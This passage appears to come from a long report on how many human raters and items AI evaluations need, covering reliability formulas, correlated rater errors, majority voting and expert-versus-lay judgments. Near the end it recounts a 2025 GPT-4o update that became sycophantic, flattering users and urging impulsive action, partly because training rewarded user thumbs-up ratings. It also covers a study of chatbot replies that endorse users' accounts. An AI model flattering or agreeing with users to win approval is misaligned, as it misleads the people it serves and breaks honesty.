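Ratings of how safe a street looks to pedestrians are much noisier. The figures in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) imply a reliability of about 0.13 for one rating of a photograph, 0.61 for ten and 0.76 for twenty. The number of raters needed also depends on whether items are shown in context. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantics, estimated that a reliability of 0.9 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context.

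Creativity falls between these extremes. In AuDrA, a public collection of over 11,000 human drawings, 50 raters scored drawings for creativity, with a median of eight ratings per drawing. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) reports a ρ of 0.39 for those ratings, which gives eight raters a reliability of 0.84. The paper uses this as a benchmark for its own test, in which AI models turn a given shape into an original drawing.

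Training does not necessarily make raters agree. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) analysed the fluency scores that about 80 trained raters gave to 140 short speeches, nearly all by learners of English. The reliability of a single rater was only 0.37, but that of the average of all 80 was 0.98. By the Spearman–Brown formula, seven raters would have reached 0.8 and 16 would have reached 0.9, so the other 64 added less than 0.08.

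### Ten linguists were not enough

Better instructions sometimes help a panel more than extra raters do. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025), two or three linguists usually rated the machine-written sentences in each language. In four of the languages, the scores depended more on which linguist was rating than on which model had written the sentence.

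A larger test in Kanuri, a language of West and Central Africa, measured how many linguists were needed. Four models each wrote 100 sentences, and ten native-speaking linguists rated all 400 for readability and naturalness from 1 to 7. The target was a reliability of 0.5, which counts as "moderate" on a common scale by Koo and Li. Five or six linguists were enough to reach it for sentences by two Claude models, but the ratings of sentences by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 stayed below it even with all ten.

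Reaching 0.75, which counts as "good" on the same scale, takes three times as many raters as reaching 0.5. That would mean 15 to 18 linguists for the Claude sentences and more than 30 for the others, and linguists for this language are hard to find.

The lead reviewer found that GPT-4o's sentences, which were supposed to be in Kanuri, were in good Hausa instead. Under the instructions, sentences in the wrong language should get a low score, and seven linguists each gave GPT-4o's an average of 1.4 or less. The other three rated GPT-4o highest of the four models, two of them with averages of 6.6 or more. With only two linguists, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's average was 5.86 points wide on a scale from 1 to 7. More linguists would have narrowed the interval, but the average would still have fallen between the two groups' scores. DeRenzi and colleagues recommend training reviewers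 and checking their consistency early. Explicitly telling reviewers to give a 1 to anything that was not Kanuri might have helped more than adding ten linguists.

The figures may also be low because DeRenzi and colleagues calculated reliability separately for each model's sentences. If all of GPT-4o's sentences were equally wrong, reliability would have been close to zero even if the linguists had nearly agreed, because there was little difference in quality to detect. Low reliability can mean that raters disagree or that the items are too similar, so an organiser should look at the scores before recruiting more raters.

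### The ceiling set by correlated errors

The calculation so far assumes that raters make independent errors, which is not the case if they share a bias. Suppose the errors of any two raters correlate at r. This is a different quantity from ρ, which is the correlation between their whole scores. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (K − 1)r)/K times that of one rater's error, so K raters are worth only

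$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

independent ones. If r is 0.2, ten raters are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6. Twenty are worth 4.2, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 1/r, which is 5.

Making raters' errors less alike can therefore help more than adding raters. Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth 5.3 independent ones, more than any number of raters whose errors correlate at 0.2. The ceiling assumes that every pair of raters is equally correlated, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions against applying it to panels with a more complicated structure. New raters with different blind spots from the existing ones lower the average correlation and raise the ceiling.

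Keeping raters from seeing each other's scores also helps. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which people's predictions were more strongly correlated when they could see each other's, which could hurt the group's performance.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated the effective number for people who judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while nine AI judges were worth only about two. The human estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. It is probably also too high, because the right answer was whatever the majority of 100 annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

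### Reliable and biased

The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything that raters have in common as merit, including their shared bias. Suppose a confident style raises every rater's score for an answer. Merit accounts for 20% of the variance in one rater's scores, this shared bias for 16%, and errors peculiar to that rater for 64%. The bias and the individual errors together make up 80% of the variance, and a fifth of that is shared, so the correlation between two raters' errors, r, is 0.2. But their scores correlate at 0.36, because they share both merit and bias.

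| Raters | Reliability by Spearman–Brown | Share of the variation in panel averages that is merit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 47% |
| 80 | 0.98 | 54% |
| No limit | 1.00 | 56% |

A second panel of 80 would reproduce the first panel's averages almost perfectly, although nearly half of the variation in those averages is bias. The single-rater and panel reliabilities here are almost the same as in the speaking test. The speaking test's raters may have been unbiased, but their agreement cannot show it, because the reliability would be just as high if they all marked speakers down for an unfamiliar accent.

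A developer can estimate ρ from the ratings alone, but estimating r requires knowing which ratings are wrong, so the developer needs some items with known answers or a better-qualified panel for comparison.

The formula also overestimates repeatability when the raters on one panel share a bias that the next panel lacks. This may be why the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 agreed less than expected from their reviewers' individual scores. The formula also assumes that added raters resemble the existing ones, so *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats its projection for a mixed panel of AI judges as an upper bound.

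### Majority votes and the Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for having a large panel vote on a question of fact is a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and each rater independently has the same probability p of choosing the correct one. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises as the panel grows (keeping the number of raters odd to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

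If three raters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With eleven such raters, the majority is right 92% of the time.

If p is below one half, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. Three raters who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority 22% of the time, and eleven only 8%. Few raters are this inaccurate in general, but many are on particular items, such as the bathroom design whose flaws were visible only in the 3D file.

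A panel's overall accuracy can hide items that most raters get wrong. Suppose raters vote independently on any given item, and each is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the items but only 10% of the time on the quarter that are misleading. Their average accuracy is still 70%.

| Raters | Majority correct if every item is equally hard | Majority correct if a quarter of items are misleading |
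|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75% |

Condorcet's theorem fails here because the raters tend to be wrong about the same items. The encyclopedia article *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting doesn't make votes independent, since voters may still share evidence and ways of thinking, or sit in the same noisy room. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. In their theorem, as in the table, the evidence limits how well even a very large group can do.

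Correlation also makes a unanimous verdict much less convincing. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.2 in the hidden variable that determined whether each adviser was right, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 cases, which is 10,000 times as often.

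### Estimating ρ from a pilot

Organisers do not know ρ before collecting ratings, so they have to estimate it from a pilot. Suppose four raters each score the same 30 answers. The variance among the four scores for an answer averages 1.2, which is the variance of one rater's error, including differences in leniency. The 30 average scores have a variance of 0.7. Error contributes 1.2/4 = 0.3 of that, which leaves 0.4 for real differences between answers. Single-rater reliability is then 0.4/(0.4 + 1.2), or 0.25, and it would take nine raters for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75.

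Another method is to split each item's raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' averages. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation* did this with 2,000 random splits and found an average correlation of 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula with K = 2 converts this into a full-panel reliability of 2 × 0.356/1.356, or 0.525. An organiser can then use the formula in reverse to get ρ.

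A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of ρ. In the example with 30 answers, if the scores follow bell curves, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.08 to 0.46, so the number of raters needed to reach a reliability of 0.75 could be from 4 to about 35. With 120 answers, the interval would be about half as wide, from roughly 0.15 to 0.35, and the number needed would be between 6 and 17.

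Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender allowed for this uncertainty by planning for a ρ near the bottom of the plausible range. In their pilot of 30 drawings, the estimate for creativity was 0.33, so they would need seven raters to reach a reliability of 0.75. They then resampled the drawings at random many times, recalculating ρ each time, and got a lower 95% confidence bound of 0.21. At that value they would need 12 raters, so they collected 12 ratings per drawing.

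The caution was justified. The pilot's estimate implied that 12 raters would reach a reliability of 0.85, but in the main study they reached 0.80. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.25, at which seven raters would have reached only 0.70 and missed the target. However, resampling the drawings does not account for every source of error, because the raters stay the same. If a pilot's raters are unusually like-minded, its estimate could still be too high.

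The pilot's items should also vary as much as those in the main study, and no more. If the organiser in the earlier example had included some obviously terrible answers, the variance between answers might have been 1.2 instead of 0.4. With the same rater errors, ρ would then have been 0.5, and three raters would have seemed enough. But in a main study without the terrible answers, three raters would reach a reliability of only 0.5.

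Organisers who can recruit raters in stages can start by collecting a few ratings for every item. They can then re-estimate ρ from this set, which is much larger than the pilot, before deciding how many more ratings to buy.

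## Should a fixed budget buy more raters or more items?

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 ratings and wants to know which of two models gives better answers. One rater could judge each of 1,000 items, or 20 raters could judge each of 50. If N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item, N × K is 1,000 in both cases. A higher K makes the result for each item more repeatable, as the Spearman–Brown formula describes. But the developer wants to compare the models' averages, which become less certain as N falls.

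However the developer splits them, 1,000 ratings can reliably reveal only a fairly large difference. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers raters who choose between two models' answers. If the better model wins a share $p$ of the choices, the number of choices needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(p - 0.5)^2}.$$

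A developer needs 731 choices to reliably detect a win rate of 56%. With 1,000 choices, the smallest win rate the developer can reliably detect is about 55%. These are best cases, because Lee assumes that all the choices are independent.

Many comparisons are easier than this. Lee examined well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. In half the pairs, the winner took more than 82% of the votes (ignoring ties), and 26 votes would have been enough. In the closest tenth of pairs, the winner took 58% or less, and a comparison that close requires about 400 votes or more.

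Lee suggests estimating $p$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 choices, but a pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate when the contest is close. If a model wins 56% of 50 choices, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. At 70%, 66 choices would be enough, and at 50% there would be no difference to find. It is safer to base the number of choices on the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision.

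### Three sources of error

To see how the split matters, suppose a rater scores both models' answers to an item out of 100, and we count the difference between the two scores as one rating. A rater's leniency then cancels out, but the average difference can still be wrong for three reasons. The chosen items may happen to suit one model. The chosen raters may happen to like one model's style. The rest is a residual, which includes lapses of attention and one rater's reaction to one particular item. If R raters share the work equally, the variance of the average difference is

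$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NK}.$$

R is the total number of people, which can be much larger than K. If the same five people rate every item, R and K are both 5. If 100 people share the work and each item gets five ratings, K is still 5 but R is 100.

Suppose the three variances are 100, 9 and 400. If the same five raters judge 200 items, the variance is 100/200 + 9/5 + 400/1,000 = 2.7, and its square root, the typical error, is 1.6 points. Other ways to spend the 1,000 ratings give these errors:

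| Split | The same K raters judge every item | 100 raters share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 items, 5 ratings each | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 items, 20 ratings each | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |

The residual contributes the same amount no matter how the ratings are divided, because it depends only on their total number. If one person rates everything, that person's taste dominates the result, however many items there are. If 100 people share the work, one rating per item is best, with half the error of 20 ratings per item. A developer who can recruit freely can therefore have both many raters and many items by giving each person a different set of items.

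### Three raters and 6,960 judgments

Variation between raters can make even a large evaluation unreliable. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models summarise the emotion of sentences in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each scored all eight models' emojis for 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 6,960 judgments.

Nineteen of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant under the usual statistical test, which treats the sentences as a sample but the raters as fixed. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample too, none of the differences was significant. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three possible cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another. The raters liked different things. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while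 another gave no more for longer answers.

More sentences would not have solved this, because they don't reduce the error that comes from the raters. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with three raters, even 500,000 sentences would leave the reliability of the models' average scores below 0.8. Reaching 0.8 with the existing 290 sentences would take 27 raters. That estimate is optimistic because it treats all the variation among the eight observed averages as real, when the raters disagreed so much that chance alone could have produced it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses a similar formula to show that relying on a single AI judge puts the same kind of ceiling on reliability.

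### The case for more items

If enough different people take part, collecting one rating per item is hard to improve on. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Don't Label Twice* for binary classifiers, models that sort items into two categories, such as toxic and harmless comments. The developer compares each model's labels with human labels, some of which are wrong, and picks the model that matches more of them. With a large enough budget, the developer is most likely to pick the better model by collecting one human label per item.

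For a fixed number of labels, rating more items helps more than taking a majority vote on each item. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time. Wrong labels sometimes reward the worse model, so the measured gap between the models averages only 60% of its true size (2 × 0.8 − 1). The majority of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured gap to 79% of its true size, an improvement by a factor of 1.32. Using the same number of labels to rate three times as many items, with one rater per item, instead cuts the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

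Dorner and Hardt's proof covers only large budgets, but they also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was always best. The exceptions they name include cases where a developer needs to know a model's exact accuracy and not just which model is better, where new items are expensive, and where label errors favour the worse model, for instance because it was trained on part of the test. The proof assumes that each label comes from a randomly drawn rater, so it doesn't apply to a panel of three people who label everything.

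Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion from real ratings of translations. They used 181 English documents, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Three professional translators marked the errors in each translation. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and compared the studies in pairs. They counted a ranking as stable if every significant difference between systems in the first study was in the same direction in the second. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating for each of n documents than with two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

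How the work was allocated also made a large difference. For German, stability roughly doubled compared with random allocation when the same translator rated all the systems' versions of a document, because a harsh translator then marks down every system alike. If the organiser has already allocated the work badly, rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread recovers some of the lost stability.

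The simulated studies all drew on the same seven translators for German and six for Chinese, so they can't show whether a ranking would hold with a completely new panel. Riley and colleagues also warn that their advice may not suit raters with less training. The variance formula suggests that the advice would still apply, at least for ranking models by average score, because a noisier rater adds to the residual term, which depends on the total number of ratings and not on how many each item gets.

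### The case for more ratings per item

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have argued for collecting far more ratings per item. Their evidence comes mostly from a simulator, because hardly any real dataset has enough ratings per item to test large panels.

For each simulated item, the simulator draws a spread of opinion like those in a real dataset, such as 70% "safe" and 30% "unsafe", and then draws K human ratings from it. Model A's K answers come from the same spread, while Model B's come from a slightly distorted version. The simulator scores each model on how closely it matches the human ratings, and repeats this many times. It also repeats the process with the two models' answers mixed together, to find out how large a difference can arise by chance. If fewer than 5% of these chance differences are as large as the one between A and B, the test has detected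 that A is better. A is better by design, so any failure to detect this means the test was too weak.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) applied this method to numerical ratings that resembled seven real datasets and found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few. By one measure, mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the human mean), a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in all. Concentrating the ratings on fewer items often required a smaller total. For toxic comments, 2,000 ratings were enough when 20 comments received 100 ratings each. For hate speech in tweets about Brexit, the same size of distortion required 100,000 ratings.

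Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulator to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". For each of the five sets of ratings they tested, at least one measure detected the difference with 1,000 ratings or fewer, nearly always with more than ten per item. But the best K depended heavily on the measure. Accuracy compares only the most common label for each item, while total variation compares the share of raters who chose each label. These were the smallest budgets that worked:

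| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Extra ratings per item can make a test of accuracy worse. With 2,500 ratings in the toxicity simulation, model A outscored model B in 86% of runs at one rating per item, but in only 41% at 100 per item. When model B gives 100 answers to an item, its most common answer usually matches the crowd's despite the distortion. The test also has only 25 items at that point, so the two models often tie.

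Two features of the simulator favour a high K. First, each model gives K answers per item, so raising K also measures the models more precisely. A developer who bought only more human ratings would gain less. Second, model A is perfect, so B is never truly better on any item, which keeps the item part of the variance small, whereas real models have different strengths. The 500 ratings in the table cover only about six conversations, and a developer would be unwise to decide from so few which of two real chatbots is safer.

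### Following each rater across items

Both simulations also treat each rating as though it came from a new person. In practice, the same people rate many items, and ignoring this makes the results look more certain than they are.

In the earlier example, each of 1,000 items gets one rating. If ten people rate 100 items each, an analyst who treats the ratings as independent would divide their total variance, about 509, by 1,000 and report a typical error of 0.7 points. The correct calculation divides the variance between raters by ten, because there are only ten raters. This gives 100/1,000 + 9/10 + 400/1,000 = 1.4, or an error of 1.2 points. A two-point lead for one model would look clearly significant to the analyst, at 2.8 times the reported error, but it is only 1.7 times the real error.

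To study this question, researchers need a dataset that records who gave each rating. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which 123 people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, where people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Removing 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects. Because every rater rated every conversation, researchers can draw smaller panels from the data and keep each person's ratings together.

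In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept each rater's ratings together. They again compared a model that matched the crowd with a worse one, made by randomly altering 30% of its answers. They needed 5,000 ratings, 40 for each of 125 conversations, to detect the difference in majority-label accuracy. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, was 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It fell to 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, as if the ratings were anonymous. With 20% of the answers altered, 25,000 anonymous ratings seemed to be enough, but even 50,000 were too few when they kept each rater's ratings together.

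On the toxicity data, one rating per comment was enough for accuracy. The anonymous version needed only 500 ratings in total. But the same people had actually rated each batch of 20 comments, and accounting for this raised the total to 2,500.

That dataset has only about five raters per comment, so a simulated panel of 40 would mostly repeat the same five people. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues cut the DICES data down to five raters, the results looked much like those for toxicity. Single ratings may therefore have done well partly because so few people rated each comment, rather than because of anything special about toxicity.

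The required budget also depends on how the simulation is designed. For accuracy on the same DICES data, *Forest vs Tree* found that 1,000 ratings were enough, with one per conversation. The newer study needed 5,000, with 40 per conversation, whether or not it tracked individual raters, so tracking doesn't explain the difference. The newer study resampled the real ratings instead of drawing from fitted distributions, and it distorted the worse model differently. These choices changed the required budget fivefold, so developers should treat all such figures as rough guides.

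### Average quality or the spread of opinion

These studies disagree mostly because they used ratings for different purposes. Riley and colleagues used them to score translations and rank the systems by average quality. Dorner and Hardt, and the simulations that measure accuracy, test which model agrees more often with the majority. More items usually help with these tasks. The simulations that favour dozens of ratings per item mostly measure how well a model reproduces the whole range of human opinion. Korn and Welty (2026) draw the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of their research.

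One rating per item can't measure how much people disagree about it. Suppose 1,000 conversations get one rating each, and 300 are rated unsafe. Everyone might agree that those 300 are unsafe and the other 700 are fine, or 30% of people might object to every conversation. The average is the same in both cases, but in the first the developer needs to fix particular failures, and in the second they need to decide how much weight to give a minority, which may come from particular demographic groups.

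Measuring how divided raters are on a single conversation takes many people. If opinion is evenly split, estimating the share who object takes about 96 raters for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 24 for a margin of 20 points. Panels of this size make sense for a few contested items, but they are wasteful for finding out which of two models writes better emails.

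On DICES, the newer study needed 40 ratings per conversation even for majority-label accuracy. This may be partly because a small panel can easily pick the wrong majority on closely divided items. A developer with similarly divisive items can't assume that single ratings will be enough.

### Rankings settle before scores do

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a ranking of text-to-speech systems stabilizes as raters and items are added. In the study, 1,915 native speakers of ten Indian languages made over 120,000 pairwise comparisons of recordings from seven systems. The researchers then drew smaller samples and checked how closely each sample's ranking matched the full one, with a target rank correlation of 0.95.

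About 100 raters were enough to rank all seven systems, but ranking five took about 200. The target is stricter for a shorter list, because swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation to 0.90 among five systems but only to 0.96 among seven. With 200 raters, the ranking settled after about 1,000 sentences for five or seven systems and 500 for three.

This is still a large evaluation. The average rater made about 63 comparisons, so 100 raters would make roughly 6,000, spread over ten languages.

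The scores stayed uncertain for longer than the ranking did. With 100 raters, the 95% confidence intervals for the seven systems' scores were about 21 points wide on average. That was precise enough to identify the winner, which led by 72 points in the full results, but not to separate second place from third, which were five points apart. Even the full results didn't show which of those two was better. If the scale works like chess ratings, a five-point lead means winning about 50.8% of direct comparisons. Confirming such a lead would take over 40,000 comparisons by Lee's formula. Few developers would need to know which system was better, since users would hardly notice the difference.

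### When items are expensive

So far, a new item has cost nothing beyond the ratings it receives. This is roughly true of chatbot prompts, but not of a task like those in GDPval, which needs a realistic request and reference files from a professional. If preparing an item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ and each rating costs $c_{\text{rating}}$, and there are enough raters overall to keep the rater part small, the best number of ratings per item is

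$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{rating}}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}.$$

With the variances from the earlier example, the second fraction is 4. The best K is then 2 if an item costs as much as one rating, and 6 if it costs nine times as much. When the formula gives less than 1, as it does for nearly free items, each item should get one rating.

Developers can also split the budget unevenly. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, to find ambiguities in the task, and then moving to single labels. With 1,000 ratings, a developer could have ten people rate the same 20 items and check whether they understand the instructions in the same way, which the Kanuri linguists did not. The developer could then correct the instructions before collecting single ratings for 800 new items.

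## Where do experts and lay raters judge AI outputs differently?

The calculations so far account for differences in raters' leniency and taste, but not in what they can notice. A developer can replace one expert with several crowd workers if lay raters are only noisier than experts, but adding crowd workers will not help if experts notice faults that most lay people overlook. To find out which is true, researchers have had both groups judge the same outputs.

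### Kind words, seen two ways

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compares experts' and crowd workers' ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three experts took part. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own questions, such as whether the helper encouraged the other person to say more. The questions covered 21 qualities in total. Most of the helpers were people and not chatbots, so the study is about judging emotional support in general.

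Between two experts, the median weighted kappa across the 21 qualities was 0.58. Between the crowd and the experts' median score, it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the 21 separate figures have a median of 0.33.)

The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. In one dataset, crowd workers found strong understanding in 50% of conversations, while experts found it in 20%. Generous scoring alone would do little harm when comparing two models, since it would raise both scores, but the groups also interpreted the same words differently.

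One helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings because it treated a personal hurt as something that happens to everyone. One crowd worker agreed, but three others thought the helper was validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding. In that dataset, when the experts judged a helper dismissive, there was a 48% chance that at least one crowd worker had seen validation or understanding in the same conversation, while no two experts split in this way.

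Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd workers gave helpers credit for good intentions or put in less effort than the experts. They also conclude that neither training crowd workers nor averaging their scores closes the gap. But the evidence on training is weaker than this conclusion implies. Only one dataset came from crowd workers with an hour's training. Although only one of these workers rated each conversation, they agreed with the experts more than most of the other crowd workers did, with kappas of 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37. That dataset also used a simple three-point scale, which may have helped as much as the training.

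Agreement among experts depended partly on the question. They agreed well on whether a helper had explored the other person's feelings (a median kappa of 0.76) or given practical advice (0.77), both of which are visible in the text. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those feelings (0.29).

### Soothing a user and taking their side

A newer study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), tested both groups on a chatbot's own replies. GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers scored the replies for soothing (comforting the user), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who is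 to blame). The friend and therapist replies both soothed more than the default replies. The friend replies also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies endorsed less and reframed more.

Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies. The lay raters were 94 American adults recruited online, about three for each reply.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
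|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between single lay raters (intraclass correlation) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average compared with expert average (weighted kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Instances marked by both experts that a lay majority also marked | 86% | 67% | 60% |

The first three rows use both weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation, but the difference matters little here because this form of kappa is usually close to an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement when both use the same ratings. The choice of replies matters more, because the researchers deliberately included replies with both low and high endorsement in the experts' set, and a wider spread of replies raises either coefficient. The experts' figures are also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for endorsing runs from 0.04 to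 0.64.

The third row compares averages, which contain less random error than single scores, so it is not directly comparable with the rows above. It is possible to estimate how high these figures could have been if lay people and experts had used exactly the same standard and the lay raters had only been noisier. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three lay raters has a reliability of about 0.53 for soothing, and the average of the two experts about 0.89. The highest correlation to expect between two noisy averages is the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

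$$\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.89} \approx 0.68.$$

The observed figure was 0.53. For reframing, the limit is about 0.65 and the observed figure was 0.51. For endorsing, the limit is about 0.34 and the observed figure was 0.41, which is slightly above the limit but can happen by chance with so few replies. This rough calculation treats kappa as a correlation, but it suggests that much of the difference between the lay and expert averages came from having only three lay raters per reply, and that larger lay panels would have come closer to the experts.

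Adding lay raters would help less with spotting endorsement. The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked, and these were probably among the clearer ones, since the experts often disagreed about endorsement. If most lay people overlook an instance, a larger lay panel is more likely to miss it, as in Condorcet's theorem when raters are right less than half the time. With only 30 instances, though, the lay majority's true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

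Lay raters also scored each reply for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The friend persona averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73, scores too close to distinguish. The raters did notice some difference in manner, since they guessed the persona correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But a developer who looked only at the helpfulness scores would conclude that the choice of persona hardly mattered.

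### The errors that translators see

In machine translation, the choice of raters changed which systems ranked highest. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to re-evaluate leading systems from the 2020 WMT campaign for English to German and Chinese to English. The translators could see the whole document and marked errors using the MQM method. They ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

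Raters now mark errors in both of WMT's standard methods, MQM and Error Span Annotation, so they have to look for specific faults rather than simply reward a text for reading smoothly.

Raters still need the knowledge to recognise errors before they can mark them, though. As described earlier, WMT's raters missed most of the errors that highly skilled translators marked. A developer who wants to know whether a translated contract is accurate therefore needs a rater with the skill to translate it.

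### How users outvoted the testers of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI had to choose between the judgments of experts and those of users about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what the company knew before the launch.

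OpenAI's expert testers spent time talking to the new version of the model. They were experienced model designers, not psychologists, and they knew the company's written principles for how its models should behave. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the model, and the users seemed to like the update. The results of its formal tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy.

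OpenAI had favourable numbers from users, but some of its experts felt vaguely uneasy about the update. OpenAI launched it because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

User ratings had probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training the update. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If users reward agreement, training on their ratings will make a model more agreeable, and the model will then score well on a test based on similar ratings. Testing the update on a million users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

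OpenAI also said that behaviour problems, including personality and deception, could now block a launch, and that it would act on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests.

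The case shows that user approval can hide a serious fault, but it is weak evidence that experts' hunches are usually right. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and a tester who thought every new model was slightly off would have been right about this one too. A developer could measure how reliable such impressions are by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

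### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

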